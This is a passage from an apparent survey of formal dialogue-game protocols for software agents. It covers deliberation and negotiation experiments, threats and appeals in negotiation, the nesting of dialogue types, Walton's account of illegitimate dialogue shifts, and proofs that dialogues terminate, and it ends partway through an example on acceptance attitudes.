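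People also leave elements out. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one argument was "We should invade Iraq to depose Saddam". It included no further goal or value, so listeners could supply ones they liked and agree on the action without agreeing on the reason. It was also hard to attack, because someone who replied that Saddam had no weapons of mass destruction might have been answering a reason the speaker did not have. A protocol for such arguments therefore needs a way to make speakers supply the missing elements. Atkinson and colleagues designed their protocol, PARMA, for persuasion, but others have used the same scheme for deliberation.

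### Testing whether arguing helps

In *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*, Black and Bentley (2011) simulated pairs of agents that had to agree on an action to achieve a shared goal. Each argument was a claim that an action would achieve the goal and would promote or harm a particular value. The program gave each agent a random half of the arguments and a random ranking of the values. An attack by one argument on another failed if the agent ranked the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. An agent found an action agreeable if an argument for it survived.

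The agents took turns. Under the strategy, an agent agreed to an action it found agreeable if the other had already argued for it. Otherwise it argued for an agreeable action or against a disagreeable one, and passed if it could do neither. The baseline was to pick an action that both agents found agreeable before exchanging arguments. Black and Bentley scored a failure to agree as 0. An agreed action scored 3 if both agents would still have found it agreeable after seeing all the arguments, 2 if only one would have, and 1 if neither would.

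They varied the numbers of values and actions from 2 to 10 and ran about 1.8 million simulations. The baseline failed more than half the time, while up to 90% of the dialogues succeeded, depending on the settings. The baseline led to a better outcome than the dialogue in fewer than 3% of runs. With only two actions, however, the two methods tied more often than the dialogue did better. Arguing also takes more computation, and when there were few values, dialogue length grew exponentially with the number of arguments.

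When the agents between them had more than about 80% of all possible arguments (about 95% with only two values), an action they agreed on would probably have been disagreeable to both if they had seen all the arguments. This is partly because, in the model, nothing can attack an argument against an action, and such an argument defeats any argument for the same action that appeals to the same value. If every possible argument is present, each argument for an action is defeated, so no action is agreeable to anyone. Agents can then agree only because they have not heard all the objections. Black and Bentley doubt whether real situations contain so many of the possible arguments.

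The baseline was also weak, since its agents shared no information and gave up if their lists of agreeable actions did not overlap. Kok, Meyer and colleagues (2012), in *Testing the Benefits of Structured Argumentation in Multi-Agent Deliberation Dialogues*, used a stronger baseline, in which agents only proposed and rejected options. Across 1,000 generated scenarios, they compared these agents with agents that also argued, and could attack an argument's premises, its conclusion or the step between them. All the agents had a shared goal as well as goals of their own. The study measured the outcome's total utility to the agents and the number of moves.

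Agents that argued took about 26 moves on average and reached a utility of about 10, compared with about 14 moves and a utility of about 5 for agents that did not. Many of the dialogues without arguments ended with every proposal rejected, which counted as a utility of zero. Arguing let agents defend their proposals, so more proposals remained available at the end.

But the advantage disappeared when Kok and colleagues tried agents that proposed every option they knew and never rejected any. These agents' average utility was very similar to that of the arguing agents. In these scenarios, exchanging reasons seems to have helped mainly by making up for hasty rejections, which agents could avoid without giving any reasons. Kok and colleagues point out that arguing still produces a record of which proposals were clearly wrong, but they left the question of how to use that record to further research.

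Another simulation suggests that reasons help more when they allow agents to form new plans. Walton and colleagues report an experiment with 275 pairs of disaster-response plans, each pair containing one plan for a humanitarian organisation and one for a local authority. In one example, the authority wants to shut off a contaminated water supply, but the organisation needs water for a field hospital. After both explain their reasons and the authority adds that excavators are working on the site, the organisation decides to build the hospital elsewhere.

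Each plan had about 50 actions, and each pair of plans began with between 25 and 75 conflicts. Under one protocol, the agents could volunteer information about their circumstances. Under the other, they could argue against a proposal and explain themselves when asked, but not volunteer such information. The agents solved a median of 48% of conflicts without giving up goals when they could volunteer information, and 30% when they could not. They removed a similar number of conflicts under both protocols, but they removed more by giving up goals when they could not volunteer information (a median of 43% of conflicts, compared with 24%). The experiment shows that agents could keep more of their goals when they could explain their circumstances without being asked. It does not show that arguing is better than not arguing, because agents argued under both protocols.

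## Negotiation protocols in which agents give reasons

Agents in a negotiation are dividing something scarce, such as goods, money or time, and each wants a good share for itself. The simplest protocols give them three locutions: make an offer, accept it or reject it. *An empirical study of interest-based negotiation* (Pasquier, Hollands and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a customer who wants to rent a car for four days. The seller asks for $400 and the customer offers $150. The seller comes down to $300, its lowest price, but the customer will pay at most $250. No price suits both of them, so better haggling would not have led to a deal.

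In another version, the seller asks what the car is for. The customer wants to drive to a conference in Sydney, and the seller replies that flying would be cheaper. The customer didn't know this, and buys a ticket for $250. They reach a deal even though they still disagree about what the car is worth, and the seller might make as much on the ticket, say $100, as it would have on the car at its opening price of $400.

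Even bare offers can imply reasons. Van Laar and Krabbe (2018) argue in *The Role of Argument in Negotiation* that one can reconstruct implicit persuasion dialogues from a series of offers and counteroffers. For instance, a seller who calls $300 a last offer gives the customer a reason to stop asking for less. But with only three locutions, the customer cannot question that reason.

### The picture and the mirror

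Parsons, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing*, describe a protocol that starts with a proposal. The other agent can accept it, criticise it, make a counter-proposal or withdraw, and agents can attach reasons to their proposals, criticisms and acceptances. The negotiation ends when one of them accepts or withdraws. In their example, two agents have the following goals and information:

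| | Picture agent | Mirror agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hang a picture | Hang a mirror |
| Has | Picture, hammer, screw, screwdriver | Mirror, nail |
| Knows how to hang a picture | With a hammer and a nail | |
| Knows how to hang a mirror | With a screw and a screwdriver | With a hammer and a nail |

The picture agent also knows that the mirror agent has a nail. The negotiation then goes as follows:

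1. The picture agent asks for the nail and explains that it needs one to hang its picture.
2. The mirror agent refuses. It wants to hang a mirror, the only method it knows requires a nail, and it will not have the nail if it gives it away.
3. The picture agent replies that a screw and a screwdriver would also do for the mirror, and that it has both, does not need them and would hand them over if asked.
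4. The mirror agent has no objection to this. It gives up the nail and asks for the screw and the screwdriver.

An agent in this model accepts a proposal unless it can build an argument against it. The mirror agent's argument in step 2 relies on the planning rule that an agent who knows only one way to achieve a goal intends to get everything that method requires. Once the mirror agent learns of a second method, the rule no longer applies, and the agent loses its argument for keeping the nail.

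Both explanations were necessary. The picture agent learned from the refusal what problem it had to solve, and the mirror agent learned from the reply that a screw and a screwdriver would solve it. If the picture agent had offered to swap them for the nail without explaining, the mirror agent would have seen no use for them. Keeping the nail would not have let the mirror agent hang the mirror, since it had no hammer.

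Agents also consider how serious an objection is. An agent accepts a proposal if it can attack neither the proposal nor any step of the argument for it. If the agent can attack the argument but the argument is consistent, the two agents may still find another way to achieve what the proposer wants. If the argument is inconsistent, they need a completely new proposal.

The agreement depends on the generous assumptions that each agent believes whatever the other tells it and gives away anything it does not intend to use. If the picture agent had lied about having a screw, the mirror agent would still have handed over the nail. The agreement therefore shows only that the mirror agent had no objection left, given what it had heard, and not that the exchange was good for it. The result also depends on how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions are connected. The picture agent could not have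 found its counter-proposal under two other standard ways of connecting them.

### A protocol for buying a car

Real purchases involve many options and features. McBurney, van Eijk and colleagues (2002), in *A Dialogue Game Protocol for Agent Purchase Negotiations*, combine a dialogue game with a model of consumer decisions from marketing research. The participants are buyers, sellers and advisors, and a purchase has seven stages:

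1. Open the dialogue.
2. Inform: the buyer finds out which options are available, with their prices and features.
3. Form a consideration set: the buyer discards every option that fails a minimum requirement. If the requirement is safety, no discount can make up for failing it.
4. Select an option: the buyer ranks the remaining options, trading one feature against another.
5. Negotiate: the buyer asks to purchase an option, or asks whether a seller could supply a combination that nobody has offered.
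6. Confirm any agreement.
7. Close the dialogue.

The buyer carries out stages 3 and 4 privately. Participants must go through Inform before they enter any of stages 3 to 6, and can enter Confirm only after Negotiate. They can close the dialogue without doing either. Otherwise they can move between stages as they like, and the dialogue stays open as long as at least one buyer and one seller want to continue. A seller has a private minimum price for each option and will not sell below it.

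Each participant has an information store as well as a commitment store. Suppose a seller announces that it is willing to sell a red Mazda MX3 with a top speed of 140 miles per hour for $20,000. The announcement goes into its information store. If a buyer agrees to the purchase and both confirm it, the sale goes into the seller's commitment store and the purchase into the buyer's. Separating the stores lets a seller describe its goods without promising them to anyone. Each entry also lists the participants who received the message, so a seller can make an offer to one buyer without showing it to the others.

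This version assumes that buyers already know what they want from a car. McBurney and colleagues acknowledge that people often work this out while shopping. They sketch a second version in which the buyer asks sellers and advisors which features matter and can debate their reasons, but they leave automating it to later work. The fully developed version is therefore better suited to exchanging information about cars than to arguing about what makes a car worth buying.

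Agents can also argue about why one of them rejected an offer, as van Veenen and Prakken propose in *A Protocol for Arguing about Rejections in Negotiation*. If a buyer rejects a car because it has no child-proof locks, the seller can look for one that has them, which may save time. If the car does have them, the seller can say so and the buyer can correct the mistake, which may lead to a better deal.

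### Threats, rewards and appeals

Besides giving reasons about the offer itself, people try to influence each other by changing what will happen if the other side refuses. Kraus, Sycara and Evanchik (1998), in *Reaching Agreements through Argumentation*, took categories of argument from human negotiation and used a logic to specify how an agent can formulate and evaluate them. The categories include threats, promises of future reward, and appeals to such things as a past promise or prevailing practice. The researchers also built a negotiating agent and illustrated it in the Blocks World, a simple environment where agents move blocks and have to resolve conflicts between their plans.

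Suppose a delivery company's agent wants to load its vans at a warehouse overnight. It could threaten to take its business elsewhere, or promise to accept an unpopular time slot next month. It could also point out that the warehouse agreed to overnight loading last year, or that other warehouses allow it.

The appeals give the warehouse reasons to think the request is fair. The warehouse can dispute these reasons, for example by saying that last year's agreement has expired. The threat makes refusing worse for the warehouse. Amgoud and Prade note in *Formal Handling of Threats and Rewards in a Negotiation Dialogue* that a threatened agent may accept an offer it does not find fully acceptable, because refusing would endanger more important goals. Its acceptance then shows only that it preferred the offer to the threatened consequence. A protocol that records the agreement but not the threat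 would make the offer look more attractive than it was.

### What bare offers cannot achieve

Amgoud and Vesic (2012), in *A formal analysis of the role of argumentation in negotiation dialogues*, ask whether exchanging arguments can make a negotiation worse. In their example, two professors are choosing a research assistant. The first prefers Carla to John, and the second prefers John to Carla because John works on the second professor's topic. Both rank Mary last. If they can only name candidates, one of them has to give in, or they must settle for Mary or hire nobody. If they can also give reasons, the first professor can mention that Carla has a better publication record and has recently done interesting work on the second professor's topic. The second professor, who did not know this, then prefers Carla too.

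In the formal model, each agent has arguments for offers and arguments about facts, which can attack the arguments for offers. An offer is acceptable to an agent if at least one extension of the agent's framework contains an argument for it. Each agent ranks acceptable offers first, then offers that have no arguments for them, then offers for which it rejects every argument. New arguments can change this ranking, but offers made without arguments cannot. So if no offer is acceptable to both agents at the start, exchanging only offers will not produce one, although an agent can still make a concession.

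Amgoud and Vesic call an offer ideal if both agents would find it acceptable after seeing all the arguments either of them has. They prove that if an ideal offer exists, some exchange of arguments makes it acceptable to both. An ideal offer may not exist, because two agents can weigh the same arguments differently. Amgoud and Vesic conclude that arguing can improve the outcome but never make it worse.

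This conclusion depends on what counts as worse. A buyer may want a house because it has two bathrooms, then learn that it uses a lot of energy, which she dislikes. The sale may then fall through, although it would have gone ahead if the agents had exchanged only offers. Amgoud and Vesic hold that withdrawing is better than accepting an offer one would reject if better informed. This is reasonable from the buyer's point of view, but a designer who measures success by the number of deals would see arguing as harmful.

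The theorem also guarantees only that some exchange of arguments reaches the ideal offer. Exchanging every argument is enough, but agents may stop sooner, and a partial exchange can be worse than none. Suppose both professors initially favour Carla, and the first mentions that she was offered another job but forgets to say that she turned it down. The second may then reject her. They would have hired her if they had exchanged only names, without arguments, or if they had shared everything they knew.

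### Asking for the goal behind a demand

The seller was using interest-based negotiation when it asked why the customer wanted a car. In this approach, which Roger Fisher and William Ury developed for people, the parties discuss the interests behind a demand as well as the demand itself. Pasquier and colleagues tested it with simulated agents. Each agent with a goal had several plans for achieving it, some of which needed resources that the other agent owned. Agents could misjudge the value of resources they did not own.

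The agents first bargained, making concessions until they agreed or neither could concede more. If bargaining failed, an agent could ask why the other wanted the resources it requested. The other agent revealed the goal they served, and the first agent looked for a plan that it believed would achieve the goal more cheaply. If it found several, it recommended the one that would earn itself the most. If it found none, it could ask about the goal behind that goal. The other agent trusted the advice and adjusted its estimates until the recommended plan looked slightly cheaper than its current one. Then they bargained again.

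Pasquier and colleagues had the agents bargain first because revealing a goal too early can put an agent at a disadvantage. A seller that earns more from flights than from cars might conceal the car option once it knows that the customer only needs to reach Sydney.

They varied each agent's error from 70% too low to 70% too high in steps of 5%, which gave 841 combinations. For each combination, they generated 100 random cases and ran each with and without questions. This made 168,200 negotiations for each of three set-ups: a buyer and a seller, two agents with goals where only one could ask questions, and two agents with goals where both could. The table shows some of the results.

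| Set-up | Whose goals | Errors | Change in goals achieved per 100 negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer and seller | Buyer's | All combinations | +2.2 |
| Both can ask | Both agents' combined | All combinations | +8.1 |
| Both can ask | Both agents' combined | Both overestimate | 0 |
| Only one can ask | The asker's | Asker overestimates, other underestimates | −1.8 |

When each agent overestimated the other's resources, both offered enough for the first round of bargaining to succeed, so neither asked questions. The benefit of asking questions came from cases where an agent underestimated what it would have to pay. Questions also led to cheaper plans on average when the agents would have achieved their goals without them.

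The gains are modest, since an increase of 8.1 goals across two agents is about four per agent in every 100 negotiations. The averages also depend on the range of errors that the researchers chose. The baseline matters too, as it did in Kok and colleagues' deliberation experiment, because agents that only bargained had no way to correct their estimates of what plans would cost. A seller might have corrected many of these estimates by publishing a price list, without asking about anyone's goals.

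In the buyer and seller set-up, questions never made either side worse off, but in the other two set-ups they sometimes did. Suppose two agents have three plans each and drop a plan whenever bargaining over it fails. Without questions, they try their first plans together, then their second plans, then their third plans, which lead to a deal. With questions, one agent learns after the first failure that its third plan is cheaper than it thought, and tries that next. The other agent is still trying its second plan, so bargaining fails. By the time the other agent reaches its third plan, the first agent has already dropped its own, and they make no deal. Pasquier and colleagues say that such cases are rare. Amgoud and Vesic's theorem does not rule them out, because it does not specify the order in which agents try their options.

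The agents in these simulations also gave sincere advice. Pasquier and colleagues could not prove that agents had no incentive to lie, for example by inventing a goal or recommending a plan they knew to be expensive.

*Dialogue games that agents play within a society* (Karunatillake, Jennings and colleagues, 2009) reports other simulations, in which arguing helped less as more resources became available, and agents with imperfect knowledge did better if they argued. Arguing early in a negotiation was also more efficient than arguing late. A designer may therefore have to choose between speed and privacy, because agents that bargain before arguing keep their goals private for longer but may waste time on offers that cannot succeed.

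## Combining and nesting dialogue types

An agent that stops bargaining to argue about a fact has moved from negotiation into persuasion, and it needs a way to return to the negotiation. Suppose Paul is now trying to sell his car to Olga. She asks about its age, mileage and airbag, which is information-seeking. Paul then tries to convince her that the car is safe, which is persuasion. Finally, he asks for $8,000, she offers $6,000, and they negotiate a price.

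The agents could not complete this sale with a protocol for only one type of dialogue. They also need to agree on which type they are in. If Olga says that a car like this is worth $6,000, Paul could take it as a claim to challenge or as an offer to accept. McBurney and Parsons point out that buyers and sellers may not notice when they move from one type to another.

### Dialogue frames

Chris Reed proposed a way to represent such mixtures in 1998. In the passages that *Modelling Dialogue Types* (2007) reproduces from his paper, he pairs each type with the kind of thing it is about. Persuasion, inquiry and information-seeking concern beliefs, negotiation concerns contracts, and deliberation concerns plans. A dialogue frame records the type, the kind of object, the topic and the sequence of utterances. Paul's attempt to convince Olga would look like this:

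(persuasion, belief, *safe*, ⟨claim *safe*, why *safe*, *safe* since *airbag*, …⟩)

A frame opens when one agent proposes it and another accepts. It closes when one of them accepts or concedes the topic. Within a frame, an agent can ask to switch to another dialogue type, which allows one frame to be nested inside another. For example, Olga might interrupt the persuasion dialogue to ask when a garage last tested the airbag. If Paul agrees, an information-seeking frame opens and runs until they complete it or switch again.

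McBurney and Parsons compare dialogue frames to tape recordings, because a frame records what the agents said but not the rules for what they may say. Paul and Olga could use frames to describe the sale afterwards, but Olga's software could not use one to determine which moves are legal next.

### Three layers and five operations

McBurney and Parsons's framework has three layers. The bottom layer contains the topics, such as *safe*. The middle layer contains the dialogues, each with its own rules. In the control layer, agents hold dialogues to decide which dialogue to begin or end.

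To ask about the garage, Olga first proposes a return to the control layer, which any participant in any game may do at any time. If Paul agrees, she proposes an information-seeking dialogue about the test, which begins if he agrees again. The persuasion dialogue stays open in the meantime. They can also debate whether to switch, but no dialogue starts unless everyone in it consents.

The notation comes from propositional dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about programs, in which *a* ; *b* means "run *a*, then run *b*". Rohit Parikh had developed a related logic for games, in which one player can sometimes choose the next game. McBurney and Parsons require agreement instead. Their framework has five operations:

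| Operation | Notation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | G ; H | Complete G, then start H | They discuss safety, then price |
| Repetition | Gⁿ | Complete G *n* times | Olga goes through the same questions three times |
| Parallel running | G ∩ H | Conduct both at once until both are complete | Olga asks about the car while Paul asks about her budget |
| Embedding | G[H∣Φ] | Conduct G until the agents have made the moves Φ, complete H, then resume G | Olga interrupts the persuasion to ask about the garage |
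| Test | ⟨*p*⟩ | Check *p*, and end the innermost open dialogue if it is false | They look up whether the airbag is free of safety recalls |

Reed's frames can express all of these except parallel running and the test. If I, P and N stand for information-seeking, persuasion and negotiation, the simplest version of the sale is:

I(*car*) ; P(*safe*) ; N(*price*)

With Olga's interruption, it becomes:

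I(*car*) ; P(*safe*)[I(*test date*)∣Φ] ; N(*price*)

Here Φ is the series of moves that starts with Paul's claim that the car is safe and ends where Olga interrupts. The operations also apply to their own results, so agents can nest dialogues to any depth.

Sequence requires the agents to complete one dialogue normally before they start the next, but a persuasion dialogue can apparently end normally without persuading anyone. In McBurney and Parsons's example, a used-car seller tries to persuade a buyer to adopt three criteria for choosing a car. They fail to agree on the condition of the engine, because the buyer cannot check it without taking the car apart, but they still move on to the next criterion. Olga might likewise doubt that Paul's car is safe and still buy it if the price is low enough, so the start of their negotiation does not show that Paul persuaded her.

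McBurney and Parsons argue that their framework, unlike Reed's, can generate dialogues if designers supply a procedure for each basic type. *4, Games That Agents Play* (2007), a reader's notes on a longer version of their paper, objects that most of these procedures have yet to be written, and that much of the criticism of Reed therefore applies to their framework too. The objection is fair, because with the notation alone, Paul and Olga could agree to negotiate but would have no rules for making an offer.

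### What happens to commitments

Suppose Paul asserts during the persuasion that the airbag works. In the inner dialogue, he reads out the garage's report and has to admit that the airbag failed its last test. When the persuasion resumes, his two commitments contradict each other.

McBurney and Parsons say only that the inner dialogue's commitments may take priority over the outer one's, "or vice versa". According to the notes on the longer paper, they also expect participants to disagree about whether earlier or later commitments should take priority.

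In this case the inner commitment should prevail. Otherwise Paul could keep using a premise he has admitted is false. But giving priority to the inner dialogue can also go wrong. Suppose they open a negotiation inside the persuasion dialogue, and Olga agrees to concede *safe* if Paul takes $500 off the price. If her concession passes into the outer store, Paul wins the persuasion dialogue without giving her any reason to think the car is safe. A good rule therefore has to consider what kind of dialogue produced a commitment, as well as when the commitment was made.

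Some commitments, such as an offer to sell, also bind the speaker outside the dialogue. McBurney and Parsons call these semantic commitments, as opposed to dialogical ones. Paul's duty to defend *safe* can end with the conversation, but his promise to sell the car for $7,000 still binds him afterwards. If he has promised it to two buyers in separate dialogues, he remains committed to both even if one of the commitment stores is deleted.

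*MAIDS* (Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for closing an inner dialogue. Agents can leave the main dialogue for an inner one about how to classify something or what another agent believes or wants. The inner dialogue has its own commitment store. If all the agents agree on the disputed point, or on its negation, the result goes into the main store. If they disagree, the main store doesn't change. In both cases, the system can delete the inner store afterward, which saves computation.

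This rule keeps the conclusion but discards the reasoning behind it, as their hospital example shows. A nurse, an operator and a software assistant discuss whether a bed suits a patient. The bed is in a room for adolescents, but the nurse says they can make an exception for patients of the same gender who need the same type of care. The assistant replies that the bed is for minimal care and the patient needs intensive care, so they agree that the bed is unsuitable and return to the main dialogue. Later, the assistant needs the nurse's exception to find another bed. The agreement about the first bed does not include the exception, so the assistant has to ask the nurse whether it can be used again.

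### Legitimate and illegitimate shifts

Walton and Krabbe accept that conversations change type, but they regard some changes as illegitimate and use them to explain several traditional fallacies. Žagar (2018), in *Between fallacies and more fallacies?*, describes Walton's test. One identifies the original and new types of dialogue, then judges the shift by the goals and standards of the original. The new dialogue should support those goals, or at least not block them. It also matters whether the participants agreed to the shift.

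Olga's question about the garage passes this test, because the answer bears on whether the car is safe. Now suppose Paul threatens to sell the car to someone else unless she accepts that it is safe. This gives Olga a reason to say that the car is safe, but no reason to believe it. Walton (1993) points out in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* that a threat can be a legitimate tactic in a negotiation but out of place in a discussion meant to settle a difference of opinion.

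Walton also gives a real example from the Canadian House of Commons in 1989. During a debate on a new goods and services tax, the leader of the opposition asked why the finance minister did not apply it to all the lies his party had told in the last election, since the deficit "would disappear overnight". The minister replied that he had heard no question, only "needless abuse". Walton considers this a shift from a debate to a quarrel. The opposition leader did refer to the government's election promises, which were real commitments, but his remark did not contribute to the debate about the tax.

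McBurney and Parsons let the participants choose how to combine dialogues. In their used-car example, the buyer and seller cannot agree on which criteria to use, so they start a negotiation within their persuasion dialogue. The buyer accepts the number of previous owners as a criterion instead of the car's age, and in return the seller accepts mileage instead of the condition of the engine. McBurney and Parsons acknowledge that not everyone considers this combination valid, citing Walton and Krabbe.

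The trade seems reasonable because a buyer's criteria are partly a matter of preference, but whether an airbag works is a matter of fact. If Olga agrees to bargain over that, her consent means nobody has tricked her, but the bargain is still not evidence about the airbag. So when the outer dialogue is about a fact, a protocol needs something like Walton's test as well as a rule requiring consent.

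The control layer makes it harder to change dialogue type unnoticed, since the agents have to name each new dialogue before it begins. But Paul could still disguise his threat as a warning in an ordinary assertion, such as that people who doubt the car tend to miss their chance to buy it. A protocol that checks only the locution would allow this.

### Inquiry inside persuasion

In *An Implemented Dialogue System for Inquiry and Persuasion*, Riley, Atkinson and colleagues avoid most of these problems by fixing the order in advance. Their program combines inquiries into what is true with persuasion about what to do. The agents cooperate to achieve a goal that one of them has set, so the outer dialogue is close to a deliberation.

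Suppose Olga and her brother are looking for a way for her to get to work. Before arguing for any option, each agent opens an inquiry into the facts it uses to describe the current situation, such as whether Paul's car is still for sale. The inquiry gives each fact a truth value, unless an earlier inquiry has already done so. The inquiry has to come first because an argument for an action starts from the current circumstances, and a mistake about them could make the argument worthless.

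Olga's brother then argues that buying Paul's car would get her to work and promote convenience. Olga objects that it would harm safety. Both kinds of dialogue use the same three moves as Black and Hunter's inquiries, and again neither allows retraction. After the outer dialogue ends, the program evaluates the arguments about actions. Olga's objection defeats her brother's argument if safety ranks at least as high as convenience. If several actions remain acceptable, the agent that opened the dialogue chooses one.

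Building the program exposed a problem that the earlier specification had not addressed. Agents may describe the same situation with different propositions, so they need a way to tell whether they mean the same one. Riley and colleagues treat two descriptions as compatible if they agree on every proposition that both agents use. For example, one agent may keep track of *p*, *q*, *r* and *t*, and the other of *p*, *r* and *v*. If both hold that *p* is true and *r* is false, their descriptions match, whatever they hold about *q*, *t* and *v*. The agents could therefore miss a difference that matters. To compare descriptions, they also have to disclose everything they hold true or false about the situation, which Riley and colleagues accept because the system is closed and cooperative.

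The program shows that a designer can implement a nested dialogue in working software by leaving out much of the flexibility of McBurney and Parsons's framework. Its agents never negotiate over which dialogue type comes next, and they can hold only one persuasion dialogue per game.

### Types missing from the original six

An agent that can choose its next dialogue needs to know which type suits its situation. In *What Kind of Argument Are We Going to Have Today?*, Cogan, Parsons and McBurney (2005) try to derive the suitable type from the conditions that must hold before a dialogue starts and the outcome the agent wants. They consider only dialogues about beliefs.

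Olga cannot see Paul's belief base, so she has to choose among these dialogues according to what she thinks he believes about *p* and what she wants to achieve, although one could sort them by what the two agents actually believe.

Cogan and colleagues find some of Walton and Krabbe's conditions too strict. In persuasion, both parties are supposed to want to resolve their disagreement, but people who don't want to still get drawn into arguments with evangelists at the door. Similarly, a lost traveller may seek information from strangers without knowing whether they know the way. Cogan and colleagues therefore let an agent start persuasion whenever it believes *p* and wants the other agent to believe it, even if it doesn't know whether the other disagrees.

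Other situations fit none of the existing types. Information-seeking and inquiry both require the agent that starts them to be ignorant about *p*, but people often ask about things they already have a view on. Cogan and colleagues add four types:

| Type | What the first agent wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | To find that the other agent believes *p* | Olga thinks the car is five years old and asks Paul to confirm it |
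| Query | The other agent's argument for *p* | Olga asks why Paul thinks the car is safe |
| Query2 | To settle *p* together with an agent that has no view on it | Olga thinks the car is safe and goes through the evidence with a friend |
| Query3 | To find an acceptable argument for *p*, whatever either agent believes now | Paul and his mechanic look for a case that the car is safe |

The verify dialogue has the simplest protocol. Olga asks whether *p*, and the dialogue succeeds if Paul asserts *p* and fails otherwise. In a query, Olga always challenges Paul's answer, even if she could accept it immediately, because she wants his reasons. The query fails if she finds his argument unacceptable, but a failure may help her more than a success if she plans to argue against him afterwards.

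The protocols for Query2 and Query3 have the same steps as the inquiry protocol. One agent proposes a rule that would establish *p*, the other supplies its premise or a further rule, and they continue until they have an argument that both find acceptable. The protocols differ only in their preconditions, which concern the agents' private beliefs and intentions. A reader of the transcript therefore could not tell whether the agents wanted to find out if *p* was true or only to build a case for it. Cogan and colleagues compare Query3 to a defence lawyer and a client preparing for trial, where the lawyer wants to hear only the facts that help.

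Cogan and colleagues concede that their new types may differ only slightly from the old ones philosophically, and that designers could keep varying the preconditions almost endlessly. They expect designers to stop writing a separate protocol for every type and instead give agents smaller pieces to combine. In one such piece, which already appears in nearly all their protocols, one agent challenges a claim, the other gives the support for it, and the first accepts or challenges each part of that support in turn.

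## Termination, fixed outcomes and other tests of a protocol

Designers who assemble protocols from small pieces need a way to tell whether the result is good. In *Desiderata for dialogue-game protocols for agent interactions*, McBurney and Parsons propose thirteen tests, which the table groups by purpose.

| Purpose | Desideratum | What a protocol should do |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the participants' aims | Dialogue purpose | Have a stated objective and rules that help to achieve it |
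| | Individual purposes | Let agents pursue their own aims within that objective |
| Treat participants properly | Formal inclusiveness | Admit every agent that is qualified and willing |
| | Transparency | Make the rules known in advance, including any consequences outside the dialogue |
| | Fairness | Treat everyone equally, or state any differences openly |
| Support good reasoning | Soundness of argumentation | Follow a specific theory of argument, at least at the outset |
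| | Self-transformation | Let participants change their minds and retract commitments |
| | Externalization | Refer only to what participants observably say |
| Reach an end | Encouragement of resolution | Help the dialogue to end normally |
| | Rule-consistency | Avoid deadlocks and cycles of repeated locutions |
| | Discouragement of disruption | Discourage behaviour such as endless repetition |
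| Keep costs down | System simplicity | Use simple rules, and give each locution a specific function |
| | Computational simplicity | Demand as little computation as possible |

Self-transformation and discouragement of disruption conflict. Suppose Paul retracts the claim that his car is safe, makes it again on his next turn, then retracts it again. A ban on retraction would stop this but, as in a deliberation, would also rule out honest changes of mind. A milder rule would bar him from repeating a claim he has retracted, but then he could not return to it when new evidence supports it. McBurney and Parsons say the right balance will differ between applications.

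The list deliberately omits realism, on the grounds that software agents have no reason to copy human conversation. They can hold dialogues that people never could, such as simultaneous negotiations with thousands of participants.

The list includes no weights for the tests, and most of them require judgement. But one can prove whether every dialogue under a protocol must end.

### Why a dialogue might never end

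Prakken gives a simple example of a dialogue that can run forever:

1. White: claim *p*
2. Black: why *p*
3. White: *p* since *q*
4. Black: why *q*
5. White: *q* since *r*
6. Black: why *r*, and so on

A ban on repetition does not end the dialogue, because every move is new. The dialogue continues for as long as White can think of another premise. Prakken notes that one can generally prove termination only if premises must come from the agents' belief bases or from the undisputed context.

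Limiting premises may not be enough to ensure that a dialogue ends. An earlier protocol by Amgoud, Maudet and Parsons let an agent ask about any proposition at almost any point, so two agents could keep a dialogue going with questions about arbitrary subjects. A designer therefore has to limit questions too.

Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003), in *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues*, study very simple protocols for information-seeking, inquiry and persuasion. Agents have finite belief bases, cannot retract anything, and end the dialogue if they repeat a locution. Suppose Olga asks Paul whether his car is safe, and he says that it is. The proof that their dialogue ends goes roughly as follows:

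1. Paul may assert only what he has an argument for, so if Olga challenges his answer, he can state the premises.
2. Olga accepts or challenges each premise in turn. There are finitely many, because Paul's belief base is finite.
3. If she challenges a premise, Paul offers the premise itself as its own support.
4. This gives her no new reason to accept it. All she can do is repeat her challenge, which ends the dialogue.

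The number of moves therefore grows at most in proportion to the size of Paul's belief base. If he has 20 beliefs and Olga questions every one, they need fewer than 70 moves. A cruder proof, which relied only on the agents running out of new things to say, would allow more than a million moves, because an agent may assert any set of its beliefs. The size of the pooled beliefs limits the length of an inquiry, and the size of the larger belief base limits the length of a persuasion dialogue.

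The dialogues end quickly because agents can do so little. If Olga has a stronger objection to one of Paul's premises, the persuasion dialogue stops before he can question her grounds for it. Parsons and colleagues themselves call this "rather unnatural".

Parsons, McBurney and Wooldridge, in *Some preliminary steps towards a meta-theory for formal inter-agent dialogues*, trace the problem to how deeply agents can nest their challenges. In the simple protocols, an agent can challenge a claim and then its premises, but go no deeper. If agents can also open a new persuasion dialogue about any premise, they can keep attacking and defending objections for as long as they have something new to say. They must still stop eventually if their belief bases are finite and they cannot repeat themselves.

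### Assertion and acceptance attitudes

The termination proof assumes that Paul asserts only what he can argue for. Parsons and colleagues call such a policy an attitude, and distinguish three attitudes towards asserting a proposition and three towards accepting one:

| What the agent needs | To assert *p* | To accept *p* |
|---|---|---|
| An argument for *p* | Confident | Credulous |
| An argument for *p*, and no stronger argument for not-*p* | Careful | Cautious |
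| An acceptable argument for *p* | Thoughtful | Skeptical |

An agent builds these arguments from its own beliefs and the other agent's commitments. An argument is as strong as its weakest premise, and the model assumes that both agents agree on how strong each premise is. An attack fails if the attacked argument is stronger than the attacker, and an argument is acceptable if it belongs to the grounded extension under the attacks that succeed.

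A confident agent can assert everything that a careful or thoughtful agent can, but neither the careful nor the thoughtful agent is stricter than the other. Suppose Paul has a weak argument that his car is safe, a stronger one from a newspaper report that it is not, and a still stronger one that the report is false. He can claim that the car is safe if he is thoughtful, because the third argument defeats the second, but not if he is careful, because he then compares only the arguments for and against safety.

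Dialogues that start from the same beliefs can end differently. In an example adapted from Prakken, Paul believes that his car has an airbag and that cars with airbags are safe. Olga believes that the car is not safe, but less strongly than Paul believes either of his premises. Prakken also assumes that a bare claim is weaker than any belief. Paul opens with *claim safe*.

- If Olga is credulous, she has to concede immediately, because the claim counts as an argument for itself.
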